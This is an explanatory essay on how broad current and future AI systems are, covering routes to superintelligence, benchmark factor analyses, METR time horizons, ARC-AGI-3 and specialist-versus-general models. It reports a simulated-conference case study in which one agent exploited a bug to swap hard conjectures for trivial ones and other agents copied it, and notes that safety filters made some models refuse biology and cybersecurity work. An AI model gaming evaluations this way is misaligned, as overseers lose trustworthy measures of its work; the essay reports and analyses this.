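Reading several books in seconds makes a system faster, but keeping all of them in mind at once may let it solve new problems. Suppose a legal code has 10,000 clauses, and three of them are inconsistent when taken together, although any two are compatible. There are about 167 billion sets of three clauses, so a person who checked one set a second nonstop would need more than 5,000 years. A good lawyer would skip most of the sets, but only if it was obvious which clauses were unrelated. A system with every clause in working memory would still have to search, but it could look for connections across the whole code without rereading it.

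Current models can take in texts of this size, but Genewein and colleagues list very long texts among the things the models still handle poorly. Much of the extra breadth that large memories might bring is therefore still to come.

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence suggests that these advantages could have a drawback. People take in and give out information slowly, so they have to build deep internal models of the world and compress what they know into abstractions. A machine that can read and store almost everything may not need to do this and might never learn how. Genewein and colleagues answer that training on human data seems to produce systems that can reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they don't know whether that is enough.

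Pooling experience across copies increases breadth more directly. If each field takes ten years to master, a person can master four in a forty-year career. A thousand copies of one system could each practise a different field, and if they could then merge what they had learned, every copy would have mastered all thousand fields. No person could master that many, though a thousand human specialists would cover the same fields between them.

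The hard part is continually merging what many copies learn at work, which is still a research problem. During training, identical copies can share what they learn by averaging the adjustments each makes to the network. But developers normally freeze a model before releasing it, so copies in use can pass on their experience only through written records or a later round of training. Records of another agent's decisions can also mislead. For example, a log might include the drug a doctor gave a patient but not what the doctor had noticed about the patient, so a system that imitated the choice could learn the wrong rule.

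### Groups of agents

Genewein and colleagues think superintelligence might come from a group of AI agents, such as a fully automated company, even if none of its members was more intelligent than a person. Human organisations such as research institutes can already solve problems that no single polymath could. AI groups might also coordinate better than human ones. The AI head of a company could in some sense talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of managers.

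Human groups gain mainly by working on several parts of a problem at once and by combining the different things their members know. Parallel work mostly adds speed, while a mixture of skills gives the group a wider range than any member has. Current AI groups are often made up of copies of one model with different instructions, and Genewein and colleagues say the groups' gains often come from parallel work, not specialisation. They consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical models can gain beyond that.

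Errors can spread through such groups as easily as knowledge. The DeepMind report describes a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents at a simulated conference tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied it. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The group appeared to have solved problems that were beyond its members, but it had done so by cheating.

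### Does a bundle of specialists count?

Google plans to offer AlphaGenome 2 as a set of "Skills" on its platform for AI agents, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Google представляє модель для прогнозування впливу ДНК на клітини людини*. A general agent could then handle questions about both contract law and gene activity. A sceptic might object that this doesn't make the agent itself broader, because it would pass the gene questions to a specialised system.

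The objection is right about some bundles. A controller that only matches requests to a fixed list of programs can't do anything that isn't on the list, and it can't make plans that depend on several fields at once. In Yudkowsky's example, AlphaGo could in theory have improved its chances by having someone phone its opponent in the middle of the night, so that he played tired the next day. To think of this, a system has to understand Go, telephones, sleep and people together. Four separate specialists would each understand one part, and a simple controller wouldn't combine them.

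A bundle of systems may still have the same practical effects as a single mind. If a bundle finds a cure for a disease, the cure helps patients whether or not any one part of the bundle understood the whole treatment. Genewein and colleagues don't draw a sharp line between individuals and collectives, and they allow that one superintelligence might consist of millions of instances.

This seems right for any task that the bundle can complete. But when a new task comes along, for instance because researchers have invented a new way to measure cells, a fixed bundle will fail until engineers add another specialist. If the controller can collect the data and train the specialist itself, the system as a whole has learned a new field, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "mind".

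### AI improving AI

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence. One is scaling, which means more computing power, larger models and more data. It is the only route with a historical record to extrapolate from. Another is new kinds of algorithm, which nobody can predict in any detail. The other two are recursive improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and groups of agents. Progress could come from all four at once, and an advance on one could help the others. For example, if individual systems stopped improving near the human level, scaling could still supply millions of fast copies to work in groups.

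Genewein and colleagues compare recursive improvement to human evolution and distinguish three forms.

- **Genetic.** AI systems produce better code, chips and designs for other AI systems. In humans, the equivalent is a change in the genes.
- **Memetic.** Systems produce things that save later systems effort, such as proofs, software tools and training data. The human equivalent is culture.
- **Cooperative.** Agents specialise and work more efficiently, which frees resources for more agents and further specialisation. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food, however many books he owned.

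None of these automatically widens a system's range. AlphaZero, for example, improved by learning from its own games, but each trained copy could still play only one game. Improvement makes a system broader only if the system gets better at learning new kinds of task, or if each round of improvement adds to the kinds of task it can do.

Weak forms of recursive improvement already exist. AI systems help write research code, choose training settings and design chips. A system that improves a wide range of its own abilities without human help is still conjecture. Genewein and colleagues say that such a process could grow explosively, stall quickly or fall anywhere in between.

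### What might get in the way

The DeepMind report pairs each friction on these routes with something that might offset it. The four frictions in this table mainly affect how fast AI progresses and for how long.

| Friction | Why it might slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Money, chips and energy | Developers may not be able to keep increasing all of them | AI may earn more, or come to need less computing power |
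| Limits of neural networks | Large pretrained networks may never reach AGI, even with additions | Researchers may extend or replace current methods, perhaps with AI's help |
| Harder research | Keeping up the growth in chip power takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s | Developers could start 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours or weeks |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition may lead governments to limit AI | Economic and military competition pushes the other way |

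A shortage of training data could limit a system's breadth more directly. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text for training will run out later this decade, but they argue that systems can generate more data by running simulations, playing games against themselves, and searching for better answers to learn from. This data must be selected well, because training a model indiscriminately on its own output can make it worse. Text is also of limited use in fields where people have written little. AlphaGenome 2, for example, needed measurements from millions of cells, which laboratories had to make.

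The need for physical experiments could also limit recursive improvement to the pace of laboratory science. Better hypotheses and simulations could ease this limit by reducing the number of experiments, though some would still be needed.

The most serious of these frictions for breadth is the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis from Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because this takes an agent that experiences the physical world and turns it into symbols. Current models learn mostly from human writing, which already contains concepts such as force and causality. They may be able to recombine human concepts very quickly, using a huge memory, but may be unable to go beyond them.

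Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could arrive at general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. Hassabis has proposed a similar test of whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with the theory. He says today's systems could not.

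Genewein and colleagues also borrow a distinction from Margaret Boden, who studied creativity. People can combine familiar ideas, explore an existing set of possibilities or create an entirely new way of thinking. AlphaGo's most famous move, which surprised expert commentators in 2016, came from exploring a game that people had invented. Genewein and colleagues think AI's achievements so far, including new proofs and protein structures, come mostly from combining or exploring.

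They counter that groups of AI systems might far exceed human-level AGI even if each member stayed behind the barrier. Working in groups would help the systems outperform tens of thousands of experts, but it would add less breadth. If every member can only recombine human concepts, a larger group will just recombine more of them. Learning through direct interaction with the world is a better answer, and Genewein and colleagues say it may be necessary.

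The thought experiment also seems a little unfair to machines. It compares one model that can only read with a whole society that spent centuries observing and experimenting. A person with only a library of pre-Newtonian books would probably not arrive at general relativity either. AlphaGenome 2 learns from DNA and laboratory measurements, so a machine can find patterns that nobody has put into words. But people decided what to measure, and a pattern inside a network is not yet a concept that anyone can apply elsewhere. It is unknown whether machines can turn such patterns into concepts.

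Developers would also need a way to recognise greater breadth. No practical test measures general ability above the human level, and a system under strong pressure to raise its score may exploit flaws in a test, as the agents at the simulated conference did. Genewein and colleagues suggest using AI to write new tests automatically or judging systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that automatic tests cover general ability and not just a set of separate tasks. Scientific progress is a broader measure, but the results come slowly.

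## How broad are current AI systems?

Language models have become broader as well as more capable since 2023. By late 2026 the best of them could learn unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, operate ordinary computer software and finish programming jobs that take a person about a week. But they are still very uneven, and fail at some things most people find easy. This unevenness tends to be hard to see in published scores, because a model that beats its predecessor on one test usually beats it on most others too.

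### One number behind many scores

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in the field, measured how closely the model rankings from 17 benchmarks match. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

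Several researchers have asked how much of this pattern a single number per model could explain. Roughly, they look for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, meaning the differences between models. That sum would capture all of the variance if one underlying ability determined every score, but only about a tenth if there were ten unrelated benchmarks and a very large number of models.

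*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found that one factor explained 66% of the variance among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. In tests of people, the general factor typically explains 40–50%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, while Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half. These figures depend on the choice of models and benchmarks. A 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, cited in the *ADELE technical blog*, found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

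*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracked the common factor over time, using published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. One component captured 90% of the variance among the 19 models that had results on all five main benchmarks. Krakauer then divided the models by period and used four of the benchmarks. The share peaked at 92% in 2023 and early 2024, when developers were improving models mainly by making them larger. It fell to 80% over the next six months, and then to 64% after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A second component seemed to separate models good at long searches for a solution from models good at recall.

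If this is right, models were becoming more specialised as they became stronger, but the last period contains only four models. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent ways, so the first component would capture at least a third of the variance whatever the scores were. Krakauer accepts that so few models can't confirm a second factor.

Epoch AI uses the common factor to place models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method. Every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D on the same scale. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

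score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.2, a model 10 points higher should score 88%, and one 10 points lower should score 12%. Epoch looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. It can then compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

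The units of such a scale are partly a matter of convention. The online essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

### Why the common factor doesn't show breadth

Test scores can have a perfect common factor even when a model's range is narrow. In an invented example, three generations of a model take four tests, each scored out of 100.

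| Model | Algebra | Programming | Translation | Making coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Second | 50 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Third | 80 | 70 | 90 | 0 |

Each generation gains 30 points in algebra, programming and translation, so a single factor explains all the differences between the three models. Coffee-making doesn't affect this factor, because the models all score the same on it. Adding a hundred more tasks that all three models fail wouldn't change it either.

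Conversely, a group of extremely broad systems might have no common factor. This could happen if three systems all scored above 90 on a thousand varied tasks, and each was slightly better than the others at a different few hundred. Like the g factor in people, the common factor describes how the members of a group differ, not how much any one of them can do.

The correlations among real models also have causes other than a shared general ability. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a benchmark with results from a long period will correlate strongly with others. Krakauer adds that developers train on much the same internet text and aim for high scores on well-known benchmarks. Neither problem arises to the same degree when psychologists give a set of tests to a random sample of people.

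The benchmarks also resemble one another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% result partly as a sign that popular benchmarks keep measuring the same thing. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence because they thought the similarity of their tests might have inflated it, and that a real AGI would also have to do well on spatial tests. They preferred the term "achievement", which suggests acquired knowledge and skill more than an ability to deal with new problems.

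### Time horizons

Comparing models across different kinds of work gives a better idea of their breadth. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, does this with a measure METR had developed for software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, though the model itself is usually much faster.

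METR assumes that the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. It would have an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes.

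The comparison covered nine existing benchmarks and dates from July 2025, so the absolute figures are now history.

| Kind of task | Time horizon in 2025 | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40–100 times shorter | About the same |
| Driving, from data on Tesla's system | Measured differently | About 20 months |

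A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind software, though improving at a similar rate. Driving was falling further behind. OSWorld, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so the gap in computer use didn't always come from a lack of understanding.

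The measure hardly makes sense for some tasks. Models did almost as well on questions about hour-long videos as on those about short ones, so a video's length is a poor guide to how hard the questions are. METR also had no data on management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The related model Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on software and research tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Even the lower bound is over 50 times the coffee figure.

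*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of tasks that METR published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the figures for how long the new tasks take people are estimates.

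The update also includes tasks that require judgment, where no program can check the answer. In one task, models had to design a new AI evaluation for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models are improving, since METR rated the best model's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. But METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how fast they are improving.

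Even within one occupation, AI agents' success varies a great deal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, on research tasks done without help, the company's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, 35% at starting a training run and 25% at writing the code that serves a finished model to users. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the overall success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

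Work inside a company also seems harder for models than the tasks in METR's original set. Faisal reports calculations by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Naam estimates that the horizon for real work at an 80% success rate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google DeepMind. Projections from METR's chart were 33 to 41 times longer. Naam had to adjust the OpenAI figure, and different companies' tasks aren't strictly comparable, but measurement problems alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

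### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, a foundation co-founded by Chollet, designed the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to test how well a system learns something new. The player enters an unfamiliar two-dimensional game with no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Scoring depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people, so a player that tries everything at random scores very low.

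Early in 2026, models could hardly play the games in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the test set-up.

| Set-up | What the model keeps from earlier moves | Astra's best score | Astra's score at the "none" reasoning setting |
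|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it chooses to write for itself | 62.7% | 35.2% |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, in condensed form once it gets long | 99.9% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had tested the effect of memory that July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the set-up also began to drop the oldest moves. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarised the record when it grew too long, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

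The figures in the two rows are therefore not interchangeable. Many reports, including the news site TNW's launch coverage, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. A later TNW article, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, corrects this. With both models in the standard set-up, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

The standard set-up is better for comparing models with each other because it treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The set-up that keeps the model's memory intact seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a human player remembers what she was thinking one move ago. In that set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected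 for skill at puzzles.

ARC Prize also says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but that figure is for people collectively. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Astra has probably overtaken the average person at this kind of game, while only matching what people can do collectively.

Astra's results are good evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, an ability many researchers consider central to generality. But every game is turn-based, has fixed rules and ends at a definite goal. ARC Prize gives these limits as a reason for not calling Astra an AGI. A near-perfect score shows fast learning within one fairly small family of tasks.

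### Office work, kitchens and learning on the job

AI systems have become much better at using computers since METR's comparison. On OSWorld 2.0, a newer benchmark, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Human testers scored about 72% on the original OSWorld, but its tasks are different, so the similar scores don't show that Astra matches humans.

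Models do less well on professional work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested them on long assignments in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the assignments. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. The finance tasks required an agent to find what it needed among thousands of files.

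The overall ranking partly reflects safety filters, which made some models refuse work in biology and cybersecurity. A refusal lowers a model's score even if the model could have done the work. Without the scores for biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment, GPT-6 Astra would have come first.

A model that scores zero in law may still be able to do some legal work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released two weeks after GDPx, passed another legal benchmark more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Each assignment in that benchmark comes with a detailed brief. Whether a model can do legal work depends on how much of the job someone has already set out for it, so "can do legal work" is too vague to be a single entry in a list of abilities.

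There is much less evidence on physical work. METR's coffee figure is for a model from 2025, and its driving data are older still, so neither shows what the best systems could do by late 2026. They do suggest that a system can reason about a kitchen in words without being able to work in one, whereas a person who can explain how to make coffee can nearly always make it.

Learning on the job is another weak point. GPT-5 earned no marks for storing new long-term memories (see the section on measurement). Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can learn a lot within one session if it keeps its notes and reasoning, but a new employee also keeps improving over months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do in eight hours than to a day's work by someone who knows the job.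 METR's original tasks were also self-contained, with no back-and-forth with colleagues, so they couldn't test whether a model would pick up what its colleagues already knew.

### Do skills carry over?

The common factor and the uneven results are easier to reconcile if developers have been improving many separate skills at once. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, and benchmark scores would rise together in either. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each skill needs its own work, and developers do all of it because customers want all the skills.

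AlphaGo fits the contingent world, but early language models fit the deep world better because they beat specialised systems at many language tasks after training only to predict text.

After removing the common factor, Epoch found a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. A second component, which Epoch called "Claudiness", had high weights on tasks where the model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer or running a factory in a video game. It had negative weights on video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

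Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models became very good at agentic coding without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. This suggests skill in one field doesn't automatically bring skill in another, even when both seem to require careful reasoning. But the component was only borderline significant, and the models are now old. Krakauer found almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge, again from a small number of models.

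Neither result comes from an experiment. Companies change the size, data and training method of their models all at once, so an outsider can't tell which change caused an improvement. A direct test would be to give one of two copies of the same model extra training in mathematics, then compare both on something unrelated, such as planning a journey. Epoch suggests trying a benchmark of some unusual skill and checking whether scores on it follow the common factor. But it is hard to know which skills are unusual for a model, because developers don't disclose all of its training data.

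Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each answer and the model learns from the result. This is harder when an answer is slow to confirm or people disagree about it. If the gains carried over completely, models that can do a week of programming should also be able to design a useful evaluation, one of METR's judgment tasks. Models have improved at that too, but by much less. The gains seem to carry over only partly, and more between tasks whose answers a program can check than from those tasks to work that needs judgment.

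How far learning transfers between fields affects how broad future models will be. If transfer is limited, models could still become very broad, but every new field would need its own data and training. Developers would have little reason to pay for training in fields that nobody has thought of, and models would be less likely to develop abilities outside the human range by accident.

### Strange intelligence

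The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think the unevenness shows that people and AI systems don't belong on a single scale of intelligence. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) rejects the picture in which AI moves from narrow to human-level and then to superhuman intelligence.

Like Legg and Hutter, they judge intelligence by how well a system achieves goals across many environments, but they argue that any single score depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. One reasonable weighting might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally reasonable one gives a very different score. If abilities in different areas are only weakly related, a single number also loses most of the information.

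Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI's strengths and failures don't follow the patterns people are used to. An image classifier may recognise thousands of objects and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. One such mistake is weak evidence against a system's general ability, though critics often conclude from it that the system understands nothing. People fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a mind that didn't. A high IQ score is equally weak evidence that a system has general ability, because scores on IQ puzzles may go along with other abilities in people, but they needn't in a machine.

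They expect AI to remain strange. They think people will probably keep some advantages, even over systems that are excellent at a very wide range of tasks, as long as machines work differently from brains.

The best reply is that comparisons don't need a single correct scale, even though none exists. One system may be broader than another under every weighting of tasks that anyone would seriously propose, even if neither can do everything the other can. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

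The correlations among models also weaken part of their argument. The median correlation is 0.73, so a single index keeps a good deal of the information when it compares language models with each other, and it may work tolerably for that purpose. It would lose far more, and could be misleading, if it also covered people, because people do well at things the models share a weakness in, such as physical work.

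Their forecast doesn't follow from unevenness either. If a system were twice as good as the best human at its worst task and a thousand times as good at its best, its profile would be extremely jagged and strange, but people would have no advantage left. Whether future systems reach that point depends on how good they become at their weakest tasks, and we can't infer that from a difference in architecture.

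### Broader than people?

Current systems can do some things that no unaided person can. A language model can find a fact in a text that would take someone days to read. AlphaGenome 2 predicts the effects of changes in DNA, though it can do little else. On GDPx, single models completed assignments in fields as different as chip design and quantitative trading, and very few people could work in both.

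New discoveries are harder to classify. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians might have solved it with more time, so the result, though impressive, doesn't show that the model can do a kind of task that people can't.

Current AI systems struggle to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, learn a job over several months or work out which research project is worth doing. Many people can do the first two, though most find the third hard. Benchmarks hardly cover nursing, management and much other ordinary work, so large parts of a model's profile have not been measured.

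Whether the best models are broader than one unaided person therefore depends on the tasks and the pass mark. If the tasks include only work done through text and software, and the pass mark is modest, the best models are probably broader than any individual. With a higher pass mark, a good lawyer would pass in law, while the models tested on GDPx wouldn't pass in any field. If the tasks also include physical work and learning that lasts, an ordinary adult can do many things that the models can't, though the models can also do things that the adult can't.

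Comparing these general models with humanity and its tools is easier, at least for now. Teams of people can do nearly all the kinds of work on which the models succeed, as well as the work on which they fail. But benchmarks built from human tasks can't show whether a model has abilities that no team has. A test for such abilities would need questions that nobody can answer but whose answers somebody can check. Predictions about DNA are one example, since a laboratory can test them.

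## Will broad systems or specialised ones win out?

Even if engineers can build systems much broader than people, they may get better results for less money from many specialised ones. In programming and mathematics contests, general models overtook specialised systems within about a year. But specialised models still lead in fields such as protein structure, and extra training in one field can improve a model's work there or lower its cost. Which kind of system wins seems to depend on how much a field has in common with others.

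### The case for specialists

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues partly from biology. A generalist species has traits that suit several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them, and a change that helps it in one place often harms it in another. Goldfeder and colleagues see the same pressure to specialise in markets, where firms that perform below some standard go out of business. They expect customers to abandon AI models that are too expensive or unreliable for the work that matters, and to choose ones that fit it better.

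Machine learning has its own version of this trade-off, called negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a model worse at another. Suppose two tasks share a single adjustable number in a network, and the first goes best when the number is 2 and the second when it is 8. Training on both will settle on something like 5, which suits neither. A larger network could avoid the conflict by keeping a separate number for each task. Some developers do this on a large scale, with models that send each input to a few specialised groups of parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues take the use of these models as an admission that specialisation works better.

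That may be true of a model's internal parts, but the person using it still has one system that handles many kinds of task. The comparison with biology has a similar weakness, because a model can leave most of its parameters idle until they're needed for a task, whereas a seal can't swap its flippers for legs when it comes ashore. Training and storing the idle parameters still costs money, but breadth needn't make the model worse at any one task.

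Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at any human task and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. The AI wouldn't have to master every task at once, and they would judge it by how fast it learns new skills. They doubt that any single design will be best, and say the AI that folds our proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry". They favour systems that learn from unlabelled data and plan with an internal model of the world.

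This proposal uses a very general learning method to produce specialised systems. The same learner could specialise in proteins if trained on one dataset and in laundry if trained on another, much as AlphaZero's algorithm produced separate players for chess and Go. So Goldfeder and colleagues are arguing against broad finished systems rather than general learning methods.

Eric Drexler described an alternative to a single general agent in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He called this collection of specialised systems "comprehensive AI services". *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) summarises the idea. One service might model the world, another make plans and a third take decisions, each using the output of the one before. Each service has limited resources and pursues only a short-term goal,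 but together they can be very competent. Drexler therefore thinks the main safety concern is large collections of services, not a single powerful agent. Some services could develop and train others, so the collection could take on new kinds of work even if every service in it was narrow.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) similarly proposes "societies" of systems that are each far better than people in one field, and a way to coordinate them. It treats AGI as a description of the breadth researchers want, and argues that specialised modules are a more attainable and sustainable way to get most of the practical benefits.

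### The case for breadth

Yudkowsky believes that tasks that look different often need the same mental work. If so, a system that improves at the shared part will improve at all of them. He thinks people tend to underestimate how much is shared. For example, an ancient Greek couldn't have known that captains and smiths use the same parts of the brain. Since learning about the brain revealed this shared work, Yudkowsky expects further discoveries to reveal more, and he thinks people should adjust their beliefs now.

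But learning more about a task can also reveal a shortcut, rather than a subproblem it shares with other tasks. Some people predicted that a program would need general intelligence to play Go at a superhuman level, but AlphaGo did it without any. Although people use general abilities to play Go, the game turned out to have a narrow solution as well.

Breadth may also be cheaper because developers can reuse one model. Suppose a broad model costs $1 billion to build and $5 million to adapt to each field, while a specialist costs $50 million per field. Covering 23 fields costs $1.115 billion with the broad model and $1.15 billion with specialists, and the gap widens with every further field. Running costs can reverse this. If the broad model costs one cent more per use, using it in a field with 10 billion uses a year costs an extra $100 million annually, enough to build two specialists. Broad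 models therefore have the advantage across many fields with modest demand, but specialists have it when one field has enormous demand.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made a historical case for general methods in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a field into their programs, which helped at first. More general methods, which relied on search and learning with ever more computing power, later overtook those programs. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

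Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's lesson but say it concerns how much engineers need to know about a field, not whether a system should focus on one. As computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but Goldfeder and colleagues think the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins. AlphaZero fits this account because it was given no knowledge of chess strategy and each trained copy learned only one type of game. Sutton's examples show that general methods tend to win, but they don't show whether one broad model beats many narrow ones. Direct comparisons are the best evidence on that question.

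### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students, with six problems worth 100 points each. For the 2024 contest, OpenAI gave o1, its first reasoning model, further training on difficult programming problems and called the result o1-ioi. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the system divided each problem into its scored parts and wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part. It ran these on test inputs it had made up, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs and ranked the groups. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit human contestants had.

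With these hand-designed procedures, o1-ioi scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a more general successor that used none of these procedures. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. It scored 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow, simple program and check its faster one against it, which did part of what the hand-designed procedures had done for o1-ioi.

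The same paper gives ratings for simulated contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming website.

| System | Rating | Share of competitors it outperforms |
|---|---|---|
| o1, general | 1,673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, with only the extra training in programming | 1,807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, with the hand-designed selection as well | 2,214 | 98% |
| o3, general | 2,724 | 99.8% |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, but the advantage disappeared within one generation of models. The next general model, o3, had much more training and was rated 510 points higher than the specialised o1. OpenAI didn't test a specialised version of o3, so the comparison doesn't show whether specialisation would still have helped.

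OpenAI entered the 2025 programming contest with a group of general models, none built specially for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) reports that the group finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants. The best of the models had just earned a gold medal-level score at the mathematics olympiad, and OpenAI used it for programming without modification.

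In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) measured the effect of specialisation more directly. They tested a small and a large language model before and after extra training on worked solutions to contest problems. With one attempt at each problem from the 2025 IOI, the small model improved from 21.7% to 48.5% and the large one from 45.5% to 50.7%. The large model gained less partly because it started higher, but it also had less of the extra training.

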